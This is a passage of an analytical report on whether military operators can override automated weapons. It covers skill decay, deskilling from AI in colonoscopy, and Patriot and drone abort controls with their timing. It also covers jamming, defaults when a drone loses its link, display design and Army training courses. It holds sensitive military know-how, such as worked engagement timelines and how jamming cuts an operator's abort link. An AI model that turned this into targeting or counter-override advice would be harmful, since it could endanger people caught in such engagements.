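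*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, pools 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. When people didn't use a skill, they lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Someone returning to a console after half a year might therefore work at close to their old pace but make noticeably more mistakes, which is a problem for a person who has to decide whether to fire.

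Results vary a lot around those averages. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, participants kept about 68 percent of their reduction in errors after a year, with a plausible range of 25 to 92 percent.

The meta-analysis is also less reassuring about manual skill than the pilot studies are. The most likely explanation is that the pilots had learned to fly so thoroughly that they lost little of the skill. Mengelkoch and colleagues found that manual skills lasted only when people had first learned them well. A soldier who took a few weeks' course and has rarely used the skill since may be closer to the average participant in the meta-analysis than to a captain with 18,000 flight hours.

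### What is known about soldiers and sailors

No published study appears to have tested how well air defense crews can take over at the end of training and then retested them after months of supervising an automated system. Hawley warns that operators may lose basic control proficiency and that complex automated systems make skills harder to retain. He bases this warning on research in other fields, including aviation, and reports no scores for Patriot crews.

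Hawley's account of Patriot suggests that many soldiers never acquired the skill, since the Army tends to move them to other jobs before they become proficient. The sailors on *John S. McCain* who didn't know how to transfer steering between consoles also seem never to have learned. If such crews did poorly on a test, their skills would appear to have decayed unless someone had also tested them at the start.

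There also seems to be no public before-and-after test of drone crews' hand control or their ability to read sensor images unaided. Some drones take off, fly and land by themselves, so their operators may never learn to fly them by hand. Operators who never learned have no manual skill to lose, and taking manual control in an emergency would be new to them.

The clearest case of a force that stopped teaching a skill is the US Naval Academy's treatment of celestial navigation. To navigate by the stars, a sailor measures the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time, and uses printed tables to work out a line on which the ship must lie. The ship's position is where two or more such lines cross. The Academy decided to drop the subject after satellite navigation made it look obsolete. It reversed the decision about 15 years later, and according to Hagerott, all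 its students now receive basic instruction. The Army never went as far, and still requires trainee officers to navigate on land without GPS.

Hagerott supports the change because a sextant doesn't depend on GPS signals, which an enemy can jam or falsify. It gives a crew an independent but coarse check on GPS. A good star sight in the open ocean is accurate to a mile or two, so it would expose a false GPS position 20 miles off but not one half a mile off near a reef. A sight also requires a clear sky and takes several minutes.

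The grounding of the minesweeper USS *Guardian* on a Philippine reef in 2013 shows why reviving one skill isn't enough. Investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on GPS and digital charts and not checking their position by eye. Because the ship's digital chart misplaced the reef by several miles, the crew needed to look for the reef itself. Even a perfect star sight would only have confirmed the ship's position on an inaccurate chart.

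Teaching celestial navigation again also doesn't mean that officers can still do it at sea. No test results seem to be public, and working out a star sight is the sort of multistep mental procedure that Mengelkoch's pilots forgot within months. An officer who learned it at 20 and never used it again would probably need the manual. Even so, the Navy was wise to bring the training back while it still had people who had navigated with a sextant and could teach others.

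### Doctors who work with AI

Medical researchers have recently published better data on skill loss from AI than any armed force has. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared procedures the doctors did without this kind of AI before and after their clinics adopted it. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these procedures in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors. However, the study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI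 quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that factors other than AI might have contributed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Among the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterward. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

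The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people go back to working alone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have kept their skills because they didn't rely on the AI, which hadn't improved their results. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points. That is nearly as large as the Polish decline, although the two studies counted different things.

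Some evidence goes against the claim that beginners fail to learn when a machine helps them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had AI during their initial training did better in later colonoscopies. The evidence is weak because the study used existing records and covered only six doctors, but it suggests that a machine that points things out can sometimes teach people to see them.

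It is hard to say how much of this applies to a missile battery. In both settings, a person scans a screen while a computer marks what may be important. But a doctor steers the camera throughout, so the manual part of the job never goes away, and finds something in roughly three procedures out of ten. An air defense crew may do nothing by hand for weeks and may never see a dangerous false track. If anything, that should make skill loss worse for the crew. But the Polish doctors lost some ability to find what the AI normally found for them, whereas an operator has to find the computer's mistakes, a skill that no colonoscopy study tested.

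### Moral skill

Judgment about using force is the hardest of these skills to measure. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in papers from 2013 and 2015 that new military technology could cause "moral deskilling." Her argument draws on Aristotle's idea that people acquire good judgment through practice, as they learn a craft, and not just by memorizing rules. A soldier learns restraint by being in situations where shooting is possible, deciding whether to shoot, and living with the result alongside people who have done it well. If autonomous weapons make those decisions, fewer soldiers will get that practice.

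For overrides, this would be a moral version of Bainbridge's worry about who trains the next generation of operators. A commander deciding whether to call off a weapon near a crowd needs judgment that earlier commanders built by making such decisions themselves.

One reply is that automating tracking and aiming gives people more time to think about whether to fire. Vallor accepted that technology could also improve moral skill under the right conditions. Soldiers also do not reliably learn moral skill from combat, where they make decisions while afraid and exhausted and often never find out whom they hit. Some become callous instead of learning restraint.

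One purpose of cockpit automation was to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight, but at least some pilots used that time to think about other things. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots in their study every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. On autopilot, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, though this doesn't show that the wandering caused them.

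In the ground-robot experiment that Chen and colleagues summarized, by contrast, operators did use their freed attention for harder work. They had another demanding task waiting, while the pilots mostly did not. So automation might well help moral judgment if forces gave operators something specific to judge, for example by having them state, before they switch on automatic mode, what would make them switch it off. Without that, operators may just spend more time on duller monitoring.

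Nobody seems to have measured soldiers' moral judgment before and after they supervised autonomous weapons, so Vallor's argument is still a prediction. The prediction is most worrying for ground combat, where soldiers now make many decisions about force that a machine could take over. It matters less for missile defense, where most crews go years without a real decision to fire and have to develop their judgment in training anyway.

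### Keeping skills in use

Regular manual practice is the obvious remedy, and the evidence gives some idea of how often crews need it. If accuracy declined linearly at the rate in the meta-analysis, operators drilled every three months would lose a little under a quarter of their training gains between drills, and those drilled annually would lose nearly all of them. Forgetting usually slows with time, so the annual figure is too pessimistic, but yearly recertification still looks too rare for skills that crews don't otherwise use. Spreading the same training out also helps. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, associates spaced sessions with better retention than a single block, though many of its studies were short and some were weak.

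The content of crews' practice matters as much as its frequency. Casner and colleagues doubted that steering by hand while following the flight director's cues was enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp, because the computer still does the interpreting. In the Army's manual mode for air defense, the computer still detects and tracks aircraft, so crews who practice in that mode will rehearse the decision to shoot but not how to identify an aircraft from raw data. A battery could fill that gap cheaply on quiet shifts. With its launchers safe, the crew could hide the computer's labels, classify passing air traffic themselves and check their answers against flight plans.

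Simulators are the usual substitute for live practice, but Hawley argues that the extreme situations in which people need to intervene are the hardest to train for, and that neither routine simulator sessions nor long periods of supervising reliably develop the necessary skills. The study of airline pilots gives this some support. Pilots who said they practiced puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others on the three planted faults, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

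But in the same study, two ordinary simulated faults, a skewed heading indicator and a disabled warning, exposed weaknesses in pilots with decades of experience. Several of the military accidents also began with one inconspicuous, misleading piece of information. A simulator can easily reproduce such faults if instructors stop announcing them and keep changing them. It can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, or the fear of a missile about to land. Hawley's objection is therefore a better reason to vary simulator training than to reduce it.

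Keeping crews together would let soldiers stay in the job long enough to become good at it. A crewmate can also sometimes make up for what another has forgotten, but only if they have forgotten different things, and operators who took the same short course tend to have the same gaps. No published figures seem to compare how much skill stable and changing air defense crews retain.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate the people who oversee AI agents, to protect their attention, and find ways to preserve the skills of their field. In a military version, soldiers would alternate between supervising a system and doing the job by hand. Alternating may not be enough, because the Polish doctors were already using AI for some patients and not others when the decline appeared. Longer stretches of manual work might be more effective than switching from case to case. The Norwegian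 results are consistent with this, though the trial was not designed to test it.

Rotating operators between automated and manual work also requires a task that people can do by hand. A crew can identify aircraft by hand, and a pilot can fly a drone by hand if it has the controls for it. No one can run a ballistic missile engagement by hand, so crews on that mission can only practice recognizing a false track and stopping the system.

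## Is there time, information and a working control?

A crew that recognizes a false track still has to stop the shot. It needs a control that works, enough time to use it and a way to see that it worked. Training can't supply any of these, though it can teach the crew which control to use and how long they have.

### Seven ways to stop a weapon

This table covers the main overrides for missile batteries and armed drones. The drone rows describe typical designs, and individual systems differ.

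| Override | What the operator must know | Action | Last chance | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold authorization | That the system is in semi-automatic mode | None | The moment of approval | No launch |
| Hold fire | That a friendly or neutral aircraft is at risk | Give the order by voice or data link | Just before intercept if the missile still takes commands, otherwise launch | The battery reports that it has stopped |
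| Change mode | Which mode is on, and for which targets | Switch from automatic to semi-automatic | Before the launch command | The mode label changes, and new shots wait for approval |
| Take launchers off ready | Which launchers can fire | Order them to standby | Before the launch command | Each launcher's next status report |
| Abort a missile in flight | Which interceptor is chasing which track | Send the abort command | Just before intercept, or when the link drops | The interceptor's track ends and the target's continues |
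| Wave off a loitering munition | That the target is wrong or has changed | Send the abort command | The last seconds of the dive, or when the link drops | The video shows it pulling away |
| Preset a drone's response to a lost link | What the drone will do, and how soon | Choose the setting beforehand | When the link drops | Often none until the drone reappears |

Withholding authorization is the only control that works if the operator freezes, because all the others require someone to act. Most of the others are also useless after launch.

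Spoken orders are easy to confuse. In the US Army's December 2020 air defense manual, *FM 3-01*, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting. "Cease fire" sounds just as urgent but lets missiles in flight continue, because it is usually used to keep two batteries from shooting at the same track. If an officer sees a missile chasing a friendly jet and calls "cease fire", the order allows the missile to continue toward the jet.

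"Weapons hold," by contrast, is a standing status under which units may fire only in self-defense or on orders from above. It would not have prevented the shootdown of the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew believed it was defending itself. Like the launcher order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, these phrases can cause an accident even when everyone hears them correctly. Teaching the differences takes little time, and crews should practice them until they can apply them without thinking.

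A crew that leaves automatic mode to stop one doubtful shot during a missile attack has to approve every other shot as well, and the Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* warns that the time for those decisions is very limited. An "engage hold" order stops Patriot from automatically engaging one chosen target, while the computer keeps defending against the rest. The Army uses it mainly to avoid firing twice at the same target, and like "cease fire" it does not recall a missile already launched.

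After a Patriot missile leaves the launcher, the crew's only connection to it is through the radar. According to the US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the radar first steers the missile toward the target by radio command. Near the end of the flight, the missile picks up radar energy reflected from the target and sends what it detects to the ground, where the battery's computer works out the next steering command. This exchange continues until intercept, so there is normally a channel for an abort command.

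Some missiles depend on that channel less than others. The US Army's *FM 44-100-2*, a handbook from 2000, describes a version, designed to attack distant jamming aircraft, that can fly without the link for three times as long as the standard missile. This makes it harder to jam, but it could also fly for longer without receiving an abort command.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles while it or its operator looks for a target, then dives into it. The American manufacturer AeroVironment advertises a wave-off feature on its Switchblade munitions, which lets the operator break off an attack and try again. Suppose a dive takes 10 seconds, the video arrives one second late, the operator needs two seconds to react and the munition needs two seconds to pull up. If a school bus comes into view, the operator can avoid hitting it only if it appears in the first five seconds of the dive. A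 well-drilled operator might react a second faster, which would extend that to six.

### A missile that arrives in 44 seconds

Suppose a missile travels at 680 meters per second, about twice the speed of sound, and a battery's radar detects it 30 kilometers away. It will arrive in 44 seconds. If the battery needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile, a person has 19 seconds to decide. In practice there would be less time, because this calculation assumes that the interceptor can hit the missile at the last moment.

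The operator has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide and act within those 19 seconds, which leaves less than five seconds per step on average. The operator has time to check one or two facts, such as the track's speed or where it first appeared, but probably not to call another unit, explain the doubt and wait for an answer.

Equipment can take up the remaining time. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT (Bertuccelli, 2004), gives rough timings for a Patriot engagement: 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for an officer to check the track, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. If those last 20 seconds began only after the officer's decision, the battery in the example would be a second late even if the officer decided instantly. To fire in time, the launcher would have to prepare while the officer was still checking.

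Earlier detection helps a crew far more than faster reactions do. If the radar detected the same missile at 60 kilometers, the crew would have 63 seconds to decide instead of 19. The Iraqi ballistic missiles that Bertuccelli considers took between three and seven minutes to arrive, so a crew that learned of the launch promptly could have had time for the full minute's check. A force that wants better overrides might therefore get more from a warning network than from another week of simulator training.

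The 19 seconds also depend on the battery holding its fire. In automatic mode, it could fire as soon as it had a track, 10 seconds after detection. The crew could then only abort, but that isn't necessarily worse. If the interceptor still took 15 seconds to reach its target, the crew could keep checking until about 25 seconds after detection. If the crew aborted by mistake, it would have until 29 seconds to launch another interceptor. A crew that waited until 29 seconds to fire would have four more seconds to think but no time to launch a second interceptor. But firing first is acceptable only if the abort almost always works, because a failed abort could kill a friendly pilot.

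### When the override is the mistake

An override can work as designed and still lead to deaths. Suppose the crew in the example fires at 29 seconds, begins to doubt the track and aborts the interceptor at 35 seconds. If the missile is real, it is nine seconds away and another interceptor would need 15, so the crew can't correct the mistake even if it realizes immediately.

Bertuccelli suggests that stakes like these may explain why Patriot crews stayed in automatic mode even though their radar was known to show false targets. He roughly estimates that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than 10. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a wrong shot would kill 10, firing leads to fewer deaths on average whenever the track has more than about a 1 percent chance of being a real missile, assuming the interceptor works.

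But a conventional warhead rarely kills that many. The deadliest Scud strike of the 1991 Gulf War killed 28 American soldiers. With 28 lives at risk on the ground and two in a friendly jet, the threshold rises to about 7 percent. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, rather than a jet, the threshold is about 91 percent. An operator therefore needs to know what else could be flying there, as well as how likely the track is to be a missile. False vetoes also matter, because they will usually outnumber correct ones when the computer rarely errs.

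Nobody can work this out in 19 seconds, so commanders have to settle much of it in advance. Under the US Army's "weapons tight" status, crews may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free," they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Weapons free clearly endangers a friendly jet with a dead transponder, but weapons tight may not protect it either, because failing to send a friendly code can be one of the grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile.

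### Twenty drones and one operator

In a second illustration, one operator supervises 20 drones and checks each for 15 seconds, so a full round takes five minutes. Each drone then goes unchecked for four minutes and 45 seconds. At 25 meters per second, it flies about seven kilometers in that time.

If a drone needs 30 seconds to choose a target and hit it, an operator who checks the drones in a fixed order will complete a check before impact in only about one attack in 20. Even a highly skilled operator who never looked away from the screen would miss the other 19. An operator who had to check every drone once a minute could supervise only four.

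The obvious remedy is for drones to alert the operator before they attack. This works much better if they need approval than if they only allow time for a veto. When three drones send alerts at once, the operator can't start checking the third for 30 seconds. A drone that attacks after 20 seconds unless someone objects will have attacked by then, whereas one that needs approval will still be waiting, though it may lose its target. Alerts also can't help with errors that don't trigger them.

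### What jamming does to an override

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries the operator's commands, and the drone's receiver has to pick the commands out of that noise. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer one kilometer from the drone is 100 times as strong at the receiver as the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometers away. An operator's commands are therefore hardest to receive near an enemy position, where the drone is also most likely to attack.

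Jamming can also disrupt the commands sent to a drone more than the video it sends back, because the video receiver is near the operator and may be far from the jammer. An operator could then watch the drone dive toward the wrong vehicle while no abort command reached the drone. More training in recognizing vehicles would help the operator notice the mistake sooner, but it wouldn't help stop the attack.

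Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to let weapons finish an attack without a link to an operator, so operators tend to lose the override when the weapon is acting most independently. Just Security describes several examples from the war in Ukraine. In February 2025 Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U, which can operate where jamming blocks radio control. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator. If that is accurate, nobody can override it once it is out of contact.

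People were more involved in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact without further commands. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target after losing their link, though people piloted them for most of the flight.

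In the Ukrainian operation, people had decided what to attack before the drones lost contact, which removes much of the danger of a machine picking a target nobody intended. Choosing targets in advance does not help if the situation changes afterward. Such a change is unlikely in the last minute of an attack on a parked bomber, but a truck on a road might stop beside a bus.

Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a fiber-optic cable. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, so the operator keeps the video and the abort command. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but it is one of the few ways to resist jamming without giving up the override.

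The crew of a missile battery that loses contact with headquarters can still operate its weapons. The US Army calls this "autonomous operations," although the term has nothing to do with how automated the weapon is. The battery's commander takes full responsibility for firing and works from the last rules and orders received. The crew can still hold fire, but headquarters can't warn it that a friendly jet is returning. The Army wants units to plan several means of communication, with a backup that doesn't depend on the primary one.

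### What the weapon does on its own

Engineers call a weapon's preset response to a lost link "fail-safe" if it leads to a safe state, but which state is safe depends on where the weapon is and who is nearby.

| Default | What it achieves | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, by landing, hovering or idling | Ends the attack | The enemy may capture the vehicle, or it may block friendly ones |
| Return | Ends the attack and saves the drone | A cheap jammer can turn back an attack, and the flight home may reveal the launch site |
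| Self-destruct | Ends the attack and prevents capture | Every lost link costs a drone, and debris may hurt people below |
| Carry on | Completes the attack despite jamming | Nobody can call it off |

Suppose jamming cuts the link to six of every 10 drones before they reach their targets. If drones return when they lose the link, four of the 10 attack. If they carry on, all 10 might. A force whose drones always returned would need 25 drones to make 10 attacks, and it would probably have to justify that to soldiers under fire. The enemy also gains more from jamming drones that return, because this stops their attack, while jamming drones that carry on only removes the ability to override them.

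A force could reduce this drawback by changing the drone's default once an operator has selected a target. A drone that lost its link before then would return. One that lost it afterward could continue to the target on its own, within a set area and for a short time. This would preserve most attacks on fixed targets while preventing drones from finding new targets when out of contact.

A drone that turns back after two seconds without a signal may abandon many missions because trees or hills briefly block the link. One that waits a minute flies 1.5 kilometers at 25 meters per second before it reacts. Operators should memorize the delay, because during that time they may not be able to tell whether the drone has begun to turn.

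The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has no link to an operator, it can't get that input and must stop. A weapon without a link may continue if it is still within its time and area.

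The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version has no separate rule for this. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon that chose its own targets after losing contact would no longer meet the definition of semi-autonomous and might need senior review. Still, an explicit rule is easier for engineers to test against and for operators to remember.

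People can also prepare the area where a weapon will operate. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target by itself but relied on a map drawn by people. When a drone is out of contact, the quality of such preparation matters more than how quickly its operator can react.

### What the display has to show

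An operator with 19 seconds can use only information that is already on the screen or one action away. Bertuccelli criticizes Patriot's older display as cluttered with defended areas, weapon control areas, hidden terrain and predicted intercept points. Missile status appeared in a single color below the map, and operators lacked immediate feedback. His presentation is based on public sources and includes no operator tests, but the problems are easy to recognize in the 2003 accidents.

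The mode should be impossible to overlook, and a label such as "AUTO" may not be enough. It would be better for the display to state what will happen if the operator does nothing, such as "Will fire in 12 seconds unless stopped," so that the operator doesn't have to remember what each mode does while deciding whether a missile is real.

A displayed confidence figure, such as "97 percent missile", is useful only if about 97 of every 100 tracks that receive it turn out to be missiles in the conditions where the battery is operating. The computer calculates the figure from the same radar data that may be wrong. A figure from a test range may mean little in crowded airspace, and a learned system can be very confident about an object unlike anything in its training data. An operator who has not been told about these limits could trust the machine more because of the number.

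A few pieces of raw data would often be more useful. A display could put a track's speed, height and first point of detection beside its label and show whether the identification equipment is working. It could also show how old each reading is, because the status of a launcher that reports only periodically may have changed since its last report. When the automation is masking a fault, the display needs to show what the system is doing to keep a reading normal. Cowen and Williams give the example of rising engine power in an uncrewed boat with a fouled propeller.

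But more data can make a display worse. Cowen and Williams want designers to organize information around the operator's tasks, so that people don't have to gather it from separate pages. They describe a ship defense display by Glenn Osga that showed completed, current and upcoming tasks as icons, which let operators spend less effort searching. When a track could be a missile or an aircraft, a similar design could show only the three or four facts that best distinguish the two.

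Raytheon has redesigned the Patriot display with three-dimensional graphics, clearer status pages and a search function. COTS Journal's *Patriot air and missile defense system upgrading to gamer-style interface* reports faster reactions and less potential for error in the company's tests. But an operator who quickly approves a false track has also reacted fast, so a new display needs the same two-sided test as a training course.

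Cowen and Williams's claim that no amount of training can make up for a confusing display is too strong as a general rule. They offer no experiment to support it, and they worked for a company that sells this kind of design expertise. In 2003, Alpha battery's officers had the same kind of equipment as the crew that shot down the F/A-18, yet they held fire on a false track. They had more time, but they also knew what to look for. An excellent display would have been little help to someone who didn't know how fast a missile should be moving.

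The display has to change when it lacks the necessary information or takes too long to provide it. A force can check whether the display is too slow by timing its crews. If the best crews need 25 seconds to find and read the right data and the engagement allows only 19, more drills might save a second or two, but the display still has to change. If the best crews need eight seconds and ordinary crews need 25, the display is usable and the ordinary crews need more practice.

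## Do armed forces provide the training that override requires?

The US Army has opened several robotics and drone courses in 2026, and the published descriptions mostly cover building, operating and repairing machines. None describes a test in which a system goes wrong without warning and a student has to notice and stop it. The Army may teach more of this than it publicizes, since press releases and news stories leave out most of a syllabus. But no force seems to have published how many errors its crews catch and how many correct actions they wrongly stop, the two figures that would settle the question.

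### What the Army's courses cover

| Course | Length | Students | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics technician (390A) | 19 weeks | Warrant officers who will advise commanders | Coding, AI, operating uncrewed systems and countering an enemy's |
| Robotics and technology integrator | 18 weeks | Special operations soldiers | Designing, building and maintaining robots; networks, sensors and machine learning |
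| Drone specialist (15X) | 15 weeks | Recruits and soldiers changing jobs | Assembling, fixing and flying drones of all sizes |
| Robotics tactics for leaders | 3 weeks | Officers and senior sergeants | Capabilities and limits of robots, planning, ethics |
| AI for Soldiers | 1 week | Soldiers | Seminars, laboratory tours and demonstrations |

The robotics technicians are probably the best prepared to diagnose a strange failure. The first ten graduated at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on October 2. *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (Slayton, 2026) describes their final task, which was to design, print and code a new robot in field conditions. They had also learned to build machines that navigate with onboard sensors instead of GPS or radio signals. Someone who has written a drone's navigation code should have a fair idea of what the drone will do when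 a sensor gives it bad data.

But the technicians usually won't be the ones at the controls. They will advise commanders of brigades and similar units, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*. An adviser can do much to prepare for overrides, for example by telling the commander which conditions confuse the software and what a drone should do if it loses its link, but someone else will still have to catch the error when it happens. The tests that Lawrence and Slayton describe also have little to do with supervision. Candidates take an entrance test on basic coding, software and robotics, and the final test is the robot they build.

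The 15X drone specialists are more likely to be operating the abort control. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* that more than 250 had graduated by the end of August and that the officer in charge, Colonel Michael Gourgues, expected 770 by the end of the year. Gourgues compared the job to teaching soldiers to shoot 30 weapons instead of one rifle. If the number is literal, a 15-week course with five training days a week has two and a half days for each type of drone, including assembly and repair. That isn't long enough to learn how one model tends to go wrong, so the instructors try to produce soldiers who can learn a new drone in hours. This is sensible, but a few hours with a working drone will mostly teach a soldier how it normally behaves.

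Learning to repair drones helps with some overrides. A soldier who has replaced a faulty GPS receiver knows that the position on the screen can be wrong. But a repair starts after someone has noticed a fault, and it is usually done at a workbench with no deadline.

The leaders' course comes closer to teaching when to doubt a machine. Its second week covers the limitations of small drones and how terrain, weather and the radio spectrum affect them (Murnin, 2026, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*). The one-week course also teaches that AI has "real limitations" (U.S. Army, *Army scientists train Soldiers on how to leverage AI technologies*). Both lessons should help a commander decide whether to use a system at all. They are less likely to help an operator catch an error, since students in the Berlin experiments who had only been warned that an aid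 could fail mostly relied on it anyway.

Testing for this would take fairly little simulator time. If each of the 770 drone specialists flew two half-hour runs, one with an unannounced fault and one with an odd reading that turned out to be correct, the total would be 770 hours. If 80 percent caught the fault, the Army would know how often the course's students catch faults to within about three percentage points. It would also learn how often they wrongly override a system that is working properly. Two runs are too few to assess any one student, because a single success could be luck, but the combined results would show whether the course works.

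### What the exercises test

Several of these courses have students train against a simulated enemy. According to *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026), the integrators finish with a two-week exercise against a live opponent who is free to improvise. The drone specialists fly against an opposing force in contested environments, which presumably include some jamming. Instructors on the leaders' course play an adaptive enemy and change the situation while students carry out their plans.

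A good training opponent might also try deception. But it can only interfere with what a real enemy could reach, and many of the failures that operators need to catch have other causes. Someone may leave a battery in the wrong mode at a change of shift, or a classifier may mistake a school bus for a truck. Instructors have to plant those faults themselves, and the public accounts don't mention them doing so. The accounts also don't give scores for how students coped with the opponent.

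The Army's largest recent demonstration of this technology had the same gap. From August 17 to 28, soldiers and manufacturers at Fort Bragg tested machines for breaching, which means opening a path through obstacles such as minefields. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) describes soldiers drawing digital routes and then sending self-driving pickup trucks to make the breach. Drones flew overhead, software searched aerial images for mines, and a truck-mounted shotgun turret called Edda defended the group against enemy drones. A reporter watched the turret destroy two targets (Axios, *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026).

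Each of these machines could have been used to test overrides. The software might pass over a buried mine, a truck might drift out of its lane, or the turret might start tracking a friendly drone. Allums reports no planted faults and gives no figures for how many faults occurred naturally, how often soldiers stopped a machine, or how many mines soldiers found after the software missed them.

The turret needed a person's authorization to fire. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) presents this as a sign that people still make the critical decisions. How useful the authorization is depends on when it happens. Suppose the turret can hit a drone 60 meters away and the drone approaches at 20 meters per second. A soldier would have at most three seconds to decide once the drone was in range, but would have longer to check whether it was friendly by starting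 while the turret was only tracking it. Allums writes that the system locked onto drones and shot them down within seconds, but doesn't say how many of those seconds the soldier had. Flying a few friendly drones past the turret unannounced would have been a good test of the authorization step.

Hernandez's *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* reports that an earlier round of the project, in June, concentrated on securing the data links to the machines. So the Army does seem to take losing contact seriously. The August trials were meant to develop equipment, so it would be unfair to criticize them for not certifying anyone.

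In July the Army chose four companies to build breaching prototypes that soldiers will control from beyond line of sight, and it plans to assess them in early 2027. Operators who can't see a truck will depend on the data it sends about itself. If the Army records only whether the minefield was cleared, it will miss its best chance so far to measure overrides before it buys the machines.

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, has proposed training close to what the evidence supports. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he wants units to practice in situations where AI is unavailable, has been manipulated by an enemy, or is wrong. He also wants experiments at the Army's combat training centers, where units fight realistic mock battles. These could vary how tired soldiers are and whether the AI presents its advice as a confidence score, a ranked list or a color code.

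Hay cites NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists that sometimes gave wrong cues. These crews followed the wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding. These findings are a good reason to test whole crews and to record both what the crew did and whether anyone voiced a doubt. The essay proposes these tests but does not report any. Hay writes that nobody yet knows the full extent of automation bias in Army units under combat stress.

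### Australia, Britain and Ukraine

Australia's defense department published an AI policy in March 2026, but its published doctrine doesn't yet say what standard a commander must meet when an AI recommends a target. An article on The Cove imagines the result. At 2:47 a.m., a commander has 90 seconds to authorize a strike recommended by an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94 and no procedure to follow. The article proposes five that units could try in the meantime:

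- **Call and response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, which model produced it and where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each item by name.
- **Warning flag.** The team marks any recommendation from a model that has recently changed, that an ally supplied, or whose training data is of unknown origin.
- **Second pair of eyes.** A second person with authority must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
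- **Legal script.** The legal officer asks five set questions, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- **Review.** The unit records the model, its confidence and the checks people made, and higher headquarters collects the records.

The legal officer's first question is the most likely to catch a wrong recommendation, because it sends people to evidence that the machine did not produce. Call and response would expose a missing fact, but most of what the operator reads out comes from the machine, and hearing "point nine four" aloud might make the number more persuasive. The warning flag only changes the paperwork and may trigger a later review; it doesn't stop a strike. A second approver helps if that person can see something the first one can't. The regional commander who approved the *Vincennes* engagement could not.

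Time is also a problem, because the legal officer in the example has 30 seconds, or six for each of the five questions. A practiced team might manage that if someone had already gathered the evidence. The procedures are proposals for units to adapt, and no trial of them seems to be public. The article also suggests teaching the subject to new officers and again at staff college, but acknowledges that courses change even more slowly than doctrine.

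Britain's policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, requires "appropriate human oversight," as quoted by The Cove. Wider British doctrine calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement." These phrases give commanders an aim but don't specify which faults to teach or what test score is good enough. Neither Britain nor Ukraine's drone schools appear to have published results showing how well their operators catch errors. The Ukrainian schools may well teach people to cope with jamming better than anyone else does, because their graduates face it so often.

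### Why forces put this training off

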